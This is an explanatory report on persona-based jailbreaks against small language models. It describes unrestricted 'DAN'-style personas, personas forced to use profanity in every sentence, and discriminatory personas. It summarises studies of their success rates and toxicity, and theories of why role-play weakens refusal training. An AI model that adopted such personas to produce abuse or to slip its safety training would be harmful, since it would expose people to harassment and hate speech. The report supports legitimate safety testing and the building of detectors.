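# Persona-based jailbreak prompts and toxic output in small language models

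## Small language models, safety training and persona instructions

A persona-based jailbreak is a prompt that tells a language model to answer as a character or role, and is meant to make it write text it would otherwise refuse to write. This report covers toxic text, meaning insults, threats and hate speech. The practice became common with OpenAI's ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, and people have since tried it on models of every size, including small ones that run on a phone or laptop. On a private device, the model's own training may be the only safeguard against a toxic reply.

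### What a small language model is and where it runs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A small language model has up to about 5 billion parameters, though there is no universal threshold. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models*, chose that limit because models with 7 billion parameters still ran mostly in the cloud in September 2024, and they warned that it could rise as devices gain memory. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) cites published upper bounds of roughly 5 to 10 billion, along with definitions based only on whether a model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware.

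In practice, memory limits the size of the model a phone can run. 8-bit quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter in one byte, so a model of 4 billion parameters needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. Mainstream phones offer 2 to 6 GB, according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), which puts the limit for phones at roughly 4 billion parameters. The model in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) is much smaller, with 0.3 billion parameters, and takes up 173 MB on an iPad Pro. Speed is adequate on good hardware. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a model of 2.7 billion parameters produced 18 to 21 tokens a second on two high-end phone chips, but only about 4 on a cheaper one.

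Small language models are already in ordinary products. Google's Chrome browser includes one for summarising text, and Apple runs others on its devices (*As We May Search*, 2026). Developers can also download open models and build them into their own apps. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes putting a small model into a mobile word game to write hints, lists Google's Gemma (1 to 4 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (from 0.6 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion) among the usual choices.

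Local models appeal partly because they are private. They work without a network and share no data with a third party, as *HARISSA* (2026) points out. But running a model locally also removes the protections of an online chatbot. When a request goes to a provider's server, the provider can screen both the request and the reply, keep a log, and close the account of someone who keeps asking for abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists content filters and monitoring of user interactions among the standard safeguards, and adds that filters require extra computation, which is limited on a phone. A local device has none of these protections unless somebody installs them. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes this as shifting responsibility from the model's provider to whoever deploys the model. Misuse is also harder to trace. *Can Small Language Models Reliably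 Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 59 small models, contrasts offline use with calls to a cloud service, which leave a trail.

Small models do not always lack safeguards. A company can run a small model on a server behind filters, and a hobbyist can run a much larger one offline on a workstation. Safeguards depend on who holds the weights, because anyone who can download them can also alter them. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* records numerous open models that people have retrained to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. A persona instruction is only text, so using one does not require the skill to retrain a model.

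### The chat format

A chat model, like every language model of its type, continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. The conversation starts as a list of messages, each with a role, and NVIDIA's *Data Format* lists system, user and assistant as the typical roles. The system message, or system prompt, comes first and instructs the model how to behave for the rest of the chat. The user message contains the request, and the assistant message contains the reply.

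Before the model runs, a chat template joins all the messages into one string and puts special markers where one role ends and the next begins. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, which the model then generates token by token. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that models have no built-in handling for roles. Any extra weight the model gives a system prompt over a user turn comes from training on examples in this format.

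In a commercial app, the developer normally writes the system prompt, and the user may never see it. Someone running a model on a laptop writes both the system prompt and the user messages. That person can therefore put a persona in the system prompt, which the model has been trained to follow, without any developer instructions to contradict it.

### How safety training teaches refusal

Training on a huge body of text first produces a base model, which will plausibly continue almost any text, including abusive text. Two further training stages turn it into an assistant that sometimes declines requests.

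Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each response given all the text before it. Most pairs show helpful answers. To teach refusal, developers add harmful requests, each paired with a refusal.

Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a second model to predict ratings. It trains the language model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. If the preferred reply to an abusive request is a refusal, both methods make refusing more likely.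 Some developers of small models stop after supervised fine-tuning, while others go on to DPO.

Developers can also train a model on known jailbreaks so that it learns to handle them, a method known as adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this method is limited because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers find new jailbreaks and developers then respond to them.

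Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests, not a separate rule that checks each request against a list. Training makes refusal a probable continuation of certain kinds of text. A persona instruction changes the text, so it can also change how likely the model is to refuse.

### Persona instructions, jailbreaks and the baseline

A persona instruction is text in a prompt that tells the model to answer as a given character, person or role. Most are harmless, such as requests for a patient maths tutor, a shopkeeper in a fantasy game or an interviewer to practise with. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked a public collection of 166 role prompts, such as translator, storyteller and Linux terminal, and found two jailbreaks. They also found that most jailbreak prompts are close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so software that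 looks for role-play in general would flag many innocent users.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce output that its safety training teaches it to refuse. Not all jailbreaks use a persona; some write a harmful request in Morse code, for example. A persona instruction can also raise toxicity when no one intends a jailbreak, such as when a game designer asks for a foul-mouthed villain.

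To measure a persona's effect, a tester compares the same model, requests and settings with and without the persona instruction. The persona effect is the harm score with the persona minus the baseline score without it. Common testing tools make this comparison easy to set up. In lm-evaluation-harness, for example, a single option inserts a system instruction at the start of every conversation, according to its *chat templates* documentation.

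Harm scores for jailbreak prompts can be very misleading without a baseline score for the same requests asked directly. A common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a classifier, another language model or a person) labels the reply harmful. Shen and colleagues tested several models with jailbreak prompts from online communities, many of them built on a persona. Dolly, a model of 6.9 billion parameters without RLHF, had an average ASR of 0.870 with the prompts, only slightly above its 0.857 on the bare questions. For ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the average rose from 0.410 to 0.685. The prompts therefore raised Dolly's ASR by about one percentage point and ChatGPT's by more than 27, although Dolly was by far the more harmful model.

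### Toxic text and dangerous instructions

Toxicity means rude, hateful or threatening language. Researchers usually score it from 0 to 1 with a classifier. For most of the past decade, the usual choice was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. They caution that the score measures the classifier's confidence, not severity, so a reply scored 0.8 is not twice as toxic as one scored 0.4. Researchers often pick a cut-off such as 0.5 and call everything above it toxic. The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

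Hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or race, so a reply full of general swearing can be toxic without being hate speech. Hate speech can also be calm and free of swear words, in which case it may not count as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge.

An insult does harm when someone reads it, but instructions for making a weapon do harm only if they are roughly correct and someone follows them. Safety training teaches models to refuse to produce either, and jailbreak studies tend to test them together, with most questions being requests for dangerous or otherwise forbidden advice. Shen and colleagues drew their questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time. Hate speech was one of them, alongside malware, fraud, political lobbying, and legal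 and financial advice. Wang and colleagues asked each model 70 questions, spread evenly across 14 risk categories with a similar mix of topics. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model answered the question, regardless of whether the reply contained abusive language.

The same study shows that the ASR and the toxicity of replies, which Shen and colleagues also scored, can differ widely. Prompts that only gave ChatGPT an unrestricted persona, that of an AI without rules, produced toxic replies 0.01% of the time. Prompts with a forced-phrase persona, which demanded profanity in every sentence, produced them more than 22% of the time, even when the question was an innocent one about joint pain. The average ASR of 0.685 covers both groups, but it does not measure how often either produced toxic language.

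Loose vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), a study of 13 small models, uses "toxic output" for answers to questions such as how to make a bomb. One of its test sets, AdvBench, has two separate lists, one of 500 harmful strings that an attack tries to make the model reproduce and one of 500 harmful behaviours that it tries to make the model carry out. If a table says only "AdvBench", readers cannot tell which list was used. Persona-based test sets have the same problem. One in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers 44 harm categories, including hate speech, academic cheating and disinformation, so an average over all 44 could hide a large effect on hate speech or suggest one that does not exist.

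Small models give a further reason to treat dangerous instructions and toxic text separately. According to *HARISSA*, they mainly fail on questions that need specialised knowledge or several steps of reasoning. A model of 1 billion parameters may well comply with a request to explain a dangerous procedure but get the explanation wrong. Writing abuse takes hardly any knowledge, so limited ability probably offers much less protection against toxic text.

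### Who elicits toxic text, and since when

Safety testers use persona-based jailbreak prompts to find a model's weaknesses before other people do. Abusers use them to generate toxic text so they can harass someone or easily fill a forum with hate.

Builders of toxicity detectors also have a use for persona prompts, because they need large numbers of hateful examples to train on and existing collections are small and lopsided. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, detected hate speech about religion better than hate speech about sexuality (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 89.6% and 78.3%). They had eight language models write in the voices of 2,285 personas about 34 identity groups and collected 791,000 labelled samples. They used personas because a relatively small number of users with settled views and habits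 of speech write much of the hate found online, and asking a model directly gives more uniform text. Training on these samples raised the average F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 70.7% to 78.4% on four outside benchmarks. The personas also made the models refuse less often, which helped Zhang and colleagues collect data but is also what worries people trying to prevent jailbreaks.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the earliest jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected date from December. Their first example of "DAN" ("do anything now"), the best-known unrestricted persona, appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Researchers began studying jailbreaks within weeks. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (2023) measured a toxic share of only 0.005 in ChatGPT's ordinary output, then elicited harmful language with role prompts based on an idea from a public collection.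 Later that year, *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some circulating prompts made ChatGPT answer even benign questions in toxic language, but described them as easy to recognise and patch.

Between the June and November 2023 versions of ChatGPT, the average attack success rate (ASR) of the main families of jailbreak prompts fell from 0.671 to 0.103. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, although rewording the prompts restored part of their effect. OpenAI could make that change for every user at once, whereas a model downloaded to a laptop stays the same until its owner replaces the file.

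## How personas are designed for different goals

One prompt might tell a model to answer as a strict teacher, and another might tell it to answer as an AI without rules. Both assign a role, but their writers want different results, so testers need different measures of success.

### Four features of a persona instruction

An analyst can classify any persona instruction by the source of the identity, the persona's stance towards rules or groups of people, the requirements for the form of the reply, and the instruction's place in the prompt.

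A persona's identity may be a real person, a fictional character, a profession, an imagined AI or a bare trait, meaning an adjective or group membership with no biography. Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built 162 personas for *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, including both generic identities, such as a member of a racial group, and specific ones, such as a named person from a given country. Wang, Li and colleagues took the bare traits in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* from HEXACO, a framework psychologists use to describe personality.

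Stance is harder to code because the instruction may not mention it. For political ideology, Wan and colleagues used the names of 27 historical figures alongside plain descriptions of each ideology. An instruction to speak like a fascist leader names the leader but contains no hostile words. The hostility comes from what the model learned about that person in training. An analyst who looks only for hateful wording in the instruction would code this persona as neutral.

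A persona prompt can set the form of the reply by requiring a certain word, a story format, or two replies side by side, or by banning refusals. The table classifies some common persona types by the first three features.

| Persona | Source of identity | Stance | Demand on form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | Profession | None | Explain each step |
| Pirate | Fictional character | None | "Ahoy" in every sentence |
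| Unrestricted persona | Imagined AI | Rejects rules | Often a ban on refusing |
| Forced-phrase persona | Any | Often none | Given words, such as profanity |
| Discriminatory persona | Any | Hostile to a group | Often none |

A persona can go in the system prompt or in the user's message. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) put its 90 personas in the system prompt. Wan and colleagues put the persona in the same prompt as the line of dialogue the model had to answer. Human-written templates wrap the request inside the persona text. If two studies differ in both persona and placement, a reader cannot tell which caused a difference in their results.

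Coding the features separately also lets a tester vary one while holding the others fixed. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) did this by combining "hateful" and "nasty" personas with several instruction templates on four Chinese models, to separate the effect of the trait from that of the template. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) added control personas to a comparison of ordinary ones. When GPT-3.5 rated tweets for racism, it gave higher ratings even with the control personas than with no persona. Some of a particular persona's apparent effect may therefore come from having any persona instruction at all.

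### How researchers have sorted real jailbreak prompts

Shen and colleagues assembled the largest of the early collections from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. It holds 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these (about 9%) as jailbreaks, mainly from tags that users had attached. As a check, three people labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement).

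Shen and colleagues then clustered the jailbreaks by their wording. They computed the similarity of every pair of prompts based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5 and ran the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with many links inside the group and few to the outside. This produced 131 clusters, most of them tiny. They read and named the eleven clusters that had nine or more prompts.

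This method groups prompts that share copied or edited text, regardless of their goals. Two prompts with the same aim but different wording will fall into different clusters, while a long prompt will stay in its cluster even if someone adds a sentence demanding profanity. The clusters therefore have different kinds of defining features. "Basic", which contains the original "DAN" and its close variants, describes an imagined AI. "Virtualization" describes a fictional world, and "Exception" describes a supposed exemption from the usual rules. "Toxic" is named after a stylistic demand for profanity in every sentence.

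The toxicity of the replies seems to depend more on how the prompt tells the model to answer than on the persona it assigns. Besides the "Toxic" cluster, "Narrative", which asks for answers in a story style (over 19%), and "Opposite", in which a second role contradicts the first (over 13%), also produced far more toxic replies than "Basic". Shen and colleagues attribute the high figures to requirements to swear or to disparage ChatGPT's normal reply. However, the clusters differ in many other ways, and nobody added or removed the demand for profanity while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

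Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted by hand 78 prompts taken from one website, Jailbreak Chat, in the spring of 2023. Three of the researchers coded the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing guide, then compared their codes and revised the list until they agreed on ten patterns, grouped into three types. A prompt could belong to more than one type. "Pretending", which changes the setting of the conversation but still seeks an answer to the forbidden question, appeared in 76 prompts (97.44%). "Privilege escalation", such as a claim that the model is in a special mode, appeared in about 18%, and "attention shifting", such as hiding the question in a translation task, in about 6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretending is so common because it takes no technical knowledge.

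The pretending category is broader than personas because it also includes requests presented as scientific experiments, which give the model no character to play. The 78 texts all came from one site, so they show what a particular community was sharing at the time and are weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, designed their taxonomy to help software detect jailbreaks. They grouped techniques into seven families by how they get around a model's safeguards. Role play belongs to the family of impersonation and fictional scenarios, and has a subtype called "virtual AI" for imagined systems such as an unrestricted persona. Claims that the model is in administrator mode, or that someone has already jailbroken it, belong to a separate family. People mix the two, so the taxonomy allows several labels for one conversation.

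To test the scheme, Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students in Rome spend two hours each trying to break Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter Italian and English model. Of the 1,364 conversations the students produced, 696 (51.0%) used impersonation or fiction. Role play combined with another technique appeared 331 times, and 240 of those cases involved a virtual AI. Impersonation or fiction made up 97% of the earlier collection, but that website stored finished texts written for ChatGPT, while the students improvised against a different model and some asked directly, so the gap doesn't show that pretending has become less common.

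The taxonomy improved detection. Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. Because all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test did not measure how often GPT-5 would flag innocent role play. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. With the taxonomy, its average recall for the seven families (the share of the correct labels it found) rose only from 0.22 to 0.26.

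The three schemes record how a prompt works but not, with any consistency, what kind of text its writer wanted. An analyst interested in toxicity therefore has to code the goal separately.

### Answers without restrictions

A user who uses an unrestricted persona wants the model to answer whatever they ask next, and the tone of the answer hardly matters. A test for this goal therefore measures whether the model answered. Shen and colleagues applied this criterion strictly. If they asked how to do something harmful and the model only explained the concept, they counted the attempt as a failure.

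Liu and colleagues read the replies and judged whether each one fell within a use that OpenAI's policy prohibited. The success rate depended heavily on the questions. In two of their eight areas, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, every attempt succeeded on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because ChatGPT had no working restriction on those topics. Such questions raise the average but don't measure how well the prompts work. In the area that includes hate and harassment, the success rate was 73% on GPT-3.5 and 45% on GPT-4.

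A jailbreak can succeed on a hate speech question without producing hate speech. Shen and colleagues measured an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.587 for hate speech questions with jailbreak prompts on ChatGPT, against a baseline of 0.133. One such question asked for examples of hate speech against particular groups, and the reply suggested kinds of abuse without writing any out. That reply was harmful, but a toxicity classifier might well give it a low score.

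A persona can also work against the goal it was designed for. ChatGPT answered 96.7% of the political lobbying questions when asked directly, but only 89.6% with jailbreak prompts. In one case, the model declined to write campaign emails because the character it was playing had a different purpose in life. Refusals like this don't come from safety training, but a tester who only counts refusals would mistake them for a safeguard.

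### Forced phrases

A forced-phrase persona must use certain words. For example, a user might tell a model to answer as a pirate who says "ahoy" in every sentence. A simple program can check this by splitting the reply into sentences and searching each one for the word. If four out of five sentences contain it, the model has obeyed 80% of the time, or has failed under a stricter rule that requires all five.

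This string match measures whether the model obeys the persona prompt. A cheerful, correct recipe with "ahoy" in every sentence passes, while a reply that mocks the user's cooking but never says "ahoy" fails, even though only the second is hostile. If the persona used a swear word instead of "ahoy", the recipe would still express no hostile opinion about anyone, but a toxicity classifier would probably score it much higher because of the added vocabulary.

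In *SweEval*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) deliberately use a similar criterion. They wrote 109 tasks, such as emails, sales pitches and social messages, some of which give the model a role, like an unhappy customer. They inserted 25 swear words from each of eight languages, making 2,725 prompts per language. Human reviewers marked a reply as harmful only if it completed the task and contained the swear word. Refusals, irrelevant replies and polite versions of the message counted as harmless.

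Some of the tasks have a positive tone, so a warm message with a swear word in it counts as harmful. This is the right test for a company that wants no profanity in its emails, but it doesn't measure whether a reply expresses contempt for anyone. The 13 models (7 to 141 billion parameters) used the required word less often when it was English than when it was Hindi, Marathi, Bengali or Gujarati. Patel and colleagues think the models may avoid English swear words more often because they recognise them more reliably. If so, some of the replies counted as harmful came from models that did not understand the swear word they used.

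A tester who also wants to measure hostility can report the string match separately, then delete the required word from each reply and score the rest. The deletion will sometimes leave ungrammatical text, which may affect a classifier, but a large drop in the score would suggest that most of the toxicity came from the required word.

### Discrimination

The user of a discriminatory persona wants text that expresses or endorses prejudice against a group. Success depends on what the reply means, which cannot be judged from a list of words. Wan and colleagues distinguish harmful expression, where the model itself produces something offensive, from harmful agreement, where it agrees with something offensive that the user wrote. They divided these into five tests, each with its own pass condition, and averaged the results over ChatGPT, the older chatbot Blender, and the 7-billion-parameter versions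 of Alpaca and Vicuna.

| Test | The reply passes if | Pass rate without persona | Average pass rate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | A word list and a classifier find nothing offensive | 93.72% | 94.45% |
| Toxic continuation | Its toxicity score is below 0.5 after a toxic prompt | 87.63% | 83.09% |
| Regard | A classifier finds its attitude to people positive or neutral | 69.15% | 70.28% |
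| Stereotype agreement | Its sentiment is not positive after a stereotype | 61.11% | 60.77% |
| Toxic agreement | Its sentiment is not positive after a toxic prompt | 81.20% | 80.14% |

The models rarely used offensive language, but they failed the stereotype test about 39% of the time, with or without a persona. Testing only for offensive language would have missed this. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the tests use different prompts and the stereotype test uses positive sentiment as a rough measure of agreement, although a friendly reply can still contradict the user.

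The averages barely change with a persona because most of the 162 personas are ordinary demographic descriptions, not discriminatory ones. The averages also hide large differences between personas. On the stereotype test, ChatGPT's pass rate had a variance of about 201 across personas, or a standard deviation of roughly 14 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for Vicuna.

A discriminatory persona can keep its toxicity score low by stating its prejudice politely. Content moderation research provides evidence that automated filters miss this kind of text. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent over 107,000 comments from four datasets through AutoMod, Twitch's automated chat filter, in channels that only they could see. On some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful messages got through. When the researchers added slurs to such messages without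 changing the opinions expressed, the filter removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or support a group.

AutoMod caught only 6.8% of the hateful messages in the two datasets of implicit hate, which is close to what a well-spoken bigot would write. AutoMod is one company's product, and the comments did not come from models playing a persona. Still, a test of a discriminatory persona that used this type of filter could find almost no effect even if the replies had become much more prejudiced. The judge, whether a person or a model with suitable instructions, has to assess the claims about a group in each reply.

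### General toxicity

Some personas are meant to be unpleasant to everyone. The prompt may give only a trait, such as "nasty", or name a person known for a bad temper, without specifying a target or any words to use. The goal is toxic text of any kind, and the persona succeeds if the toxicity score rises above the baseline. Toxicity classifiers are better suited to this goal than to others, although they still make errors.

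The form the toxicity takes depends largely on the requests. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* asked the model to write about 123 entities, including genders and races, and to continue unfinished phrases. A nasty persona may well produce hate speech when asked about a religion, but it can hardly produce more than rudeness when asked about train times. A general toxicity score doesn't distinguish the two, so a tester who also cares about discrimination should score responses to requests about groups separately.

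Researchers also express the increase in toxicity in different ways. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* divides a model's toxicity with a persona by the toxicity of its default output. The persona effect is the difference between the two. A rise from 0.01 to 0.10 and a rise from 0.08 to 0.80 are both tenfold, but the persona effects are 0.09 and 0.72.

### The gap for small models

Few studies choose personas by goal, give them to small language models and report toxicity for each goal. The broad survey *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* groups its results by attack method, with a single column for human-written jailbreaks. That column would combine the results for an unrestricted persona with those for a persona that must swear.

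Two other studies cover parts of this topic. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* includes Gemma-2b, a model of about 2 billion parameters, but it used personas to rate the toxicity of existing tweets, not to generate toxic text. In *Evaluating Roleplay Jailbreak Vulnerability and Defense in Open-Source LLMs*, a student project at Aalborg University, Gurung, Ghimire and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in teacher, expert and fictional-character templates and tested them on six open models, including one from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. They sorted the requests into ten areas, such as weapons, drugs and finance, none of which is hate speech or harassment, and measured the attack success rate (ASR).

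Patel and colleagues and Wan and colleagues used the clearest criteria for forced phrases and discrimination, but they tested hardly any models below 7 billion parameters. A developer who puts a 3-billion-parameter model into an app therefore cannot look up whether it is more likely to swear on command or to endorse a stereotype. They would have to test both kinds of persona themselves, with the same baseline for both and a separate success criterion for each.

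## Why a persona instruction can weaken refusal

Because a chat model writes token by token, the probability of a whole reply is a product. If x is the whole prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, then

P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A persona instruction is part of x, so it can change every factor in this product. That doesn't explain why refusal should become less likely, since an instruction to answer as a cautious lawyer might well make a model refuse more. Researchers have proposed three overlapping explanations for the weakening.

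### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argue that many jailbreaks work by setting these objectives against each other. When a user asks the model to write abuse in a character's voice, refusing means disobeying the instruction. If the reply begins in character, training to continue text plausibly also favours compliance, because text seldom reverses course after a sentence or two.

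The conflict comes partly from the training method. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4, with an objective that rewards replies people prefer but penalises moving too far from the base model's predictions. Even safety training therefore balances refusal against producing plausible text.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. It complied with 3% of the bare requests, 25% when the prompt added rules that discouraged the usual wording of a refusal, and 0% when those rules were reversed. The content of the rules therefore mattered, not just the extra text. This attack had no persona. Wei and colleagues think "DAN" works in a similar way, through its many instructions about how to play the character, but they did not test those instructions without the character.

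The explanation also accounts for results better than it predicts them. Whether a model complies or refuses, the result can be attributed afterward to the relative strength of its instruction-following and safety objectives. Predicting the result would require a separate measure of how strongly each objective influences the model, which Wei and colleagues could not get from closed models.

### Gaps in safety training

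Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can learn to write as a pirate or a film villain from novels and scripts, while its safety examples may consist almost entirely of plain requests followed by refusals in the assistant's usual voice, so the model may have learned little about refusing in character. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a similar explanation and adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its examples.

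The best evidence comes from Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play templates from Jailbreak Chat. On GPT-4, the templates' success rates ranged from 0% to 75%. On Claude, three never worked and the other worked on 9% of requests. However, Claude also refused a harmless control request inside these templates, so it had probably learned to reject the template without judging the request. It remained vulnerable to other kinds of jailbreak.

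A jailbreak can exploit a gap in safety training only if the model is able to follow the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode requests in an encoded format that worked on GPT-4, but role-play templates succeeded on it up to 97% of the time. A small model may fail to follow a long persona prompt, but simple role play takes much less skill than decoding.

The two explanations imply different results from further training. If safety training simply lacked examples of in-character refusals, adding them should remove most of the persona effect. If playing a persona and refusing harmful requests are conflicting objectives, a developer will have to give up some harmless role play to get reliable refusals. The results for Claude v1.3 fit both explanations, because its role-play refusals improved greatly but it became less useful for innocent requests in the same format.

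### The mixture account

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a blend of two text generators, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved. If w is the starting weight of the ill-behaved component, then

P(text) = w × P₋(text) + (1 − w) × P₊(text)

where P₋ is the ill-behaved component and P₊ the well-behaved one. These are not separate parts that an engineer could find in the model. P₋ might correspond roughly to the abusive sources in the training data. On this account, safety training makes w small but not zero, and a prompt then acts as evidence about which component is writing. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

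odds after the prompt = w/(1 − w) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Suppose w is 1%, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. The prompt contains five pieces of context, each three times as probable under the ill-behaved component as under the well-behaved one. Each piece multiplies the odds by 3.

| Pieces of context | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Weight of ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
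| 1 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45.0% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71.1% |

The rate of toxic replies depends on both the weight and how often each component writes one. If the ill-behaved component writes a toxic reply 80% of the time and the well-behaved one 1% of the time, the overall rate rises from about 1.8% at baseline to about 57% with the persona instruction, a persona effect of 0.55.

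Context can also favour the well-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues note that a model's own refusal does this once it is part of the conversation. A refusal that favoured the well-behaved component 9 to 1 would cancel two of the five pieces and bring the badly behaved component's weight back down to 21%.

Their main theorem is that, under their assumptions, if w is above zero, some prompt can bring the model's behaviour arbitrarily close to that of the ill-behaved component. The prompt length that guarantees this grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. If better safety training cut w tenfold in the example, to 0.1%, five pieces would raise the weight to only 20%, but seven would raise it to 69%.

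Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a related idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, with many characters instead of two components. They suggest that a model learns to simulate diverse characters in pre-training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

### Assumptions behind the 71%

The multiplication works only if each piece of context adds new evidence. Sentences in a persona description often repeat one another, and if the last four only restate the first, the weight stays near 3%. Wolf and colleagues handle this by assuming that, in text written by the ill-behaved component, each new sentence favours that component by at least a fixed average amount, however much text came before. In the example, this amount is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

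The account also assumes that the ill-behaved component behaves badly after every prompt, but real characters are more varied. A foul-mouthed chef may swear constantly without endorsing any prejudice. Giving that character more weight would raise toxicity but not discrimination, a difference that a single ill-behaved component cannot represent.

Finally, a real model may not update by Bayes' rule, and training may alter the components as well as their weights. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained toy models on synthetic text from five known sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed how much weight the models gave each source. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also changed what the models had learned about each source, and the Bayesian formula fitted less well as DPO continued.

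Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from the model, so as a stand-in they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes. After the chat model was given about three sentences written by the stand-in, its predictions moved close to the stand-in's. For the Llama models and behaviours they studied, they estimated a starting weight below one in 60 million, with each sentence favouring the ill-behaved component by more than 100 to 1. Real values may therefore be very different from 1% and 3 to 1. The test used text that an ill-behaved speaker might write, whereas a persona instruction usually describes a speaker.

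Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. The probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts. The predictions of their formula correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour in settings they had not used to fit the formula.

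But the evidence accumulated more slowly than simple multiplication implies. In the formula that fitted, N examples count as N raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, five 3-to-1 pieces of evidence would count as only about 2.2, and the weight in the worked example would reach 11%, not 71%. The mixture account therefore seems right about the direction of the change and the shape of the curve, but simple multiplication can greatly exaggerate the size of the change.

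### What activation steering adds

All three explanations can fit the same replies, so researchers have also looked inside models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. To find a direction for a trait, researchers average the activations over text that shows the trait and subtract the average over text that shows its opposite. Activation steering adds a multiple of this direction, v, to the activations h while the model is writing:

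h → h + m × v

Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, and m sets the strength of the steering. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as changing a persona's starting weight, while the prompt still supplies evidence as before. If this is right, a persona should have similar effects whether a tester introduces it through the prompt or through steering.

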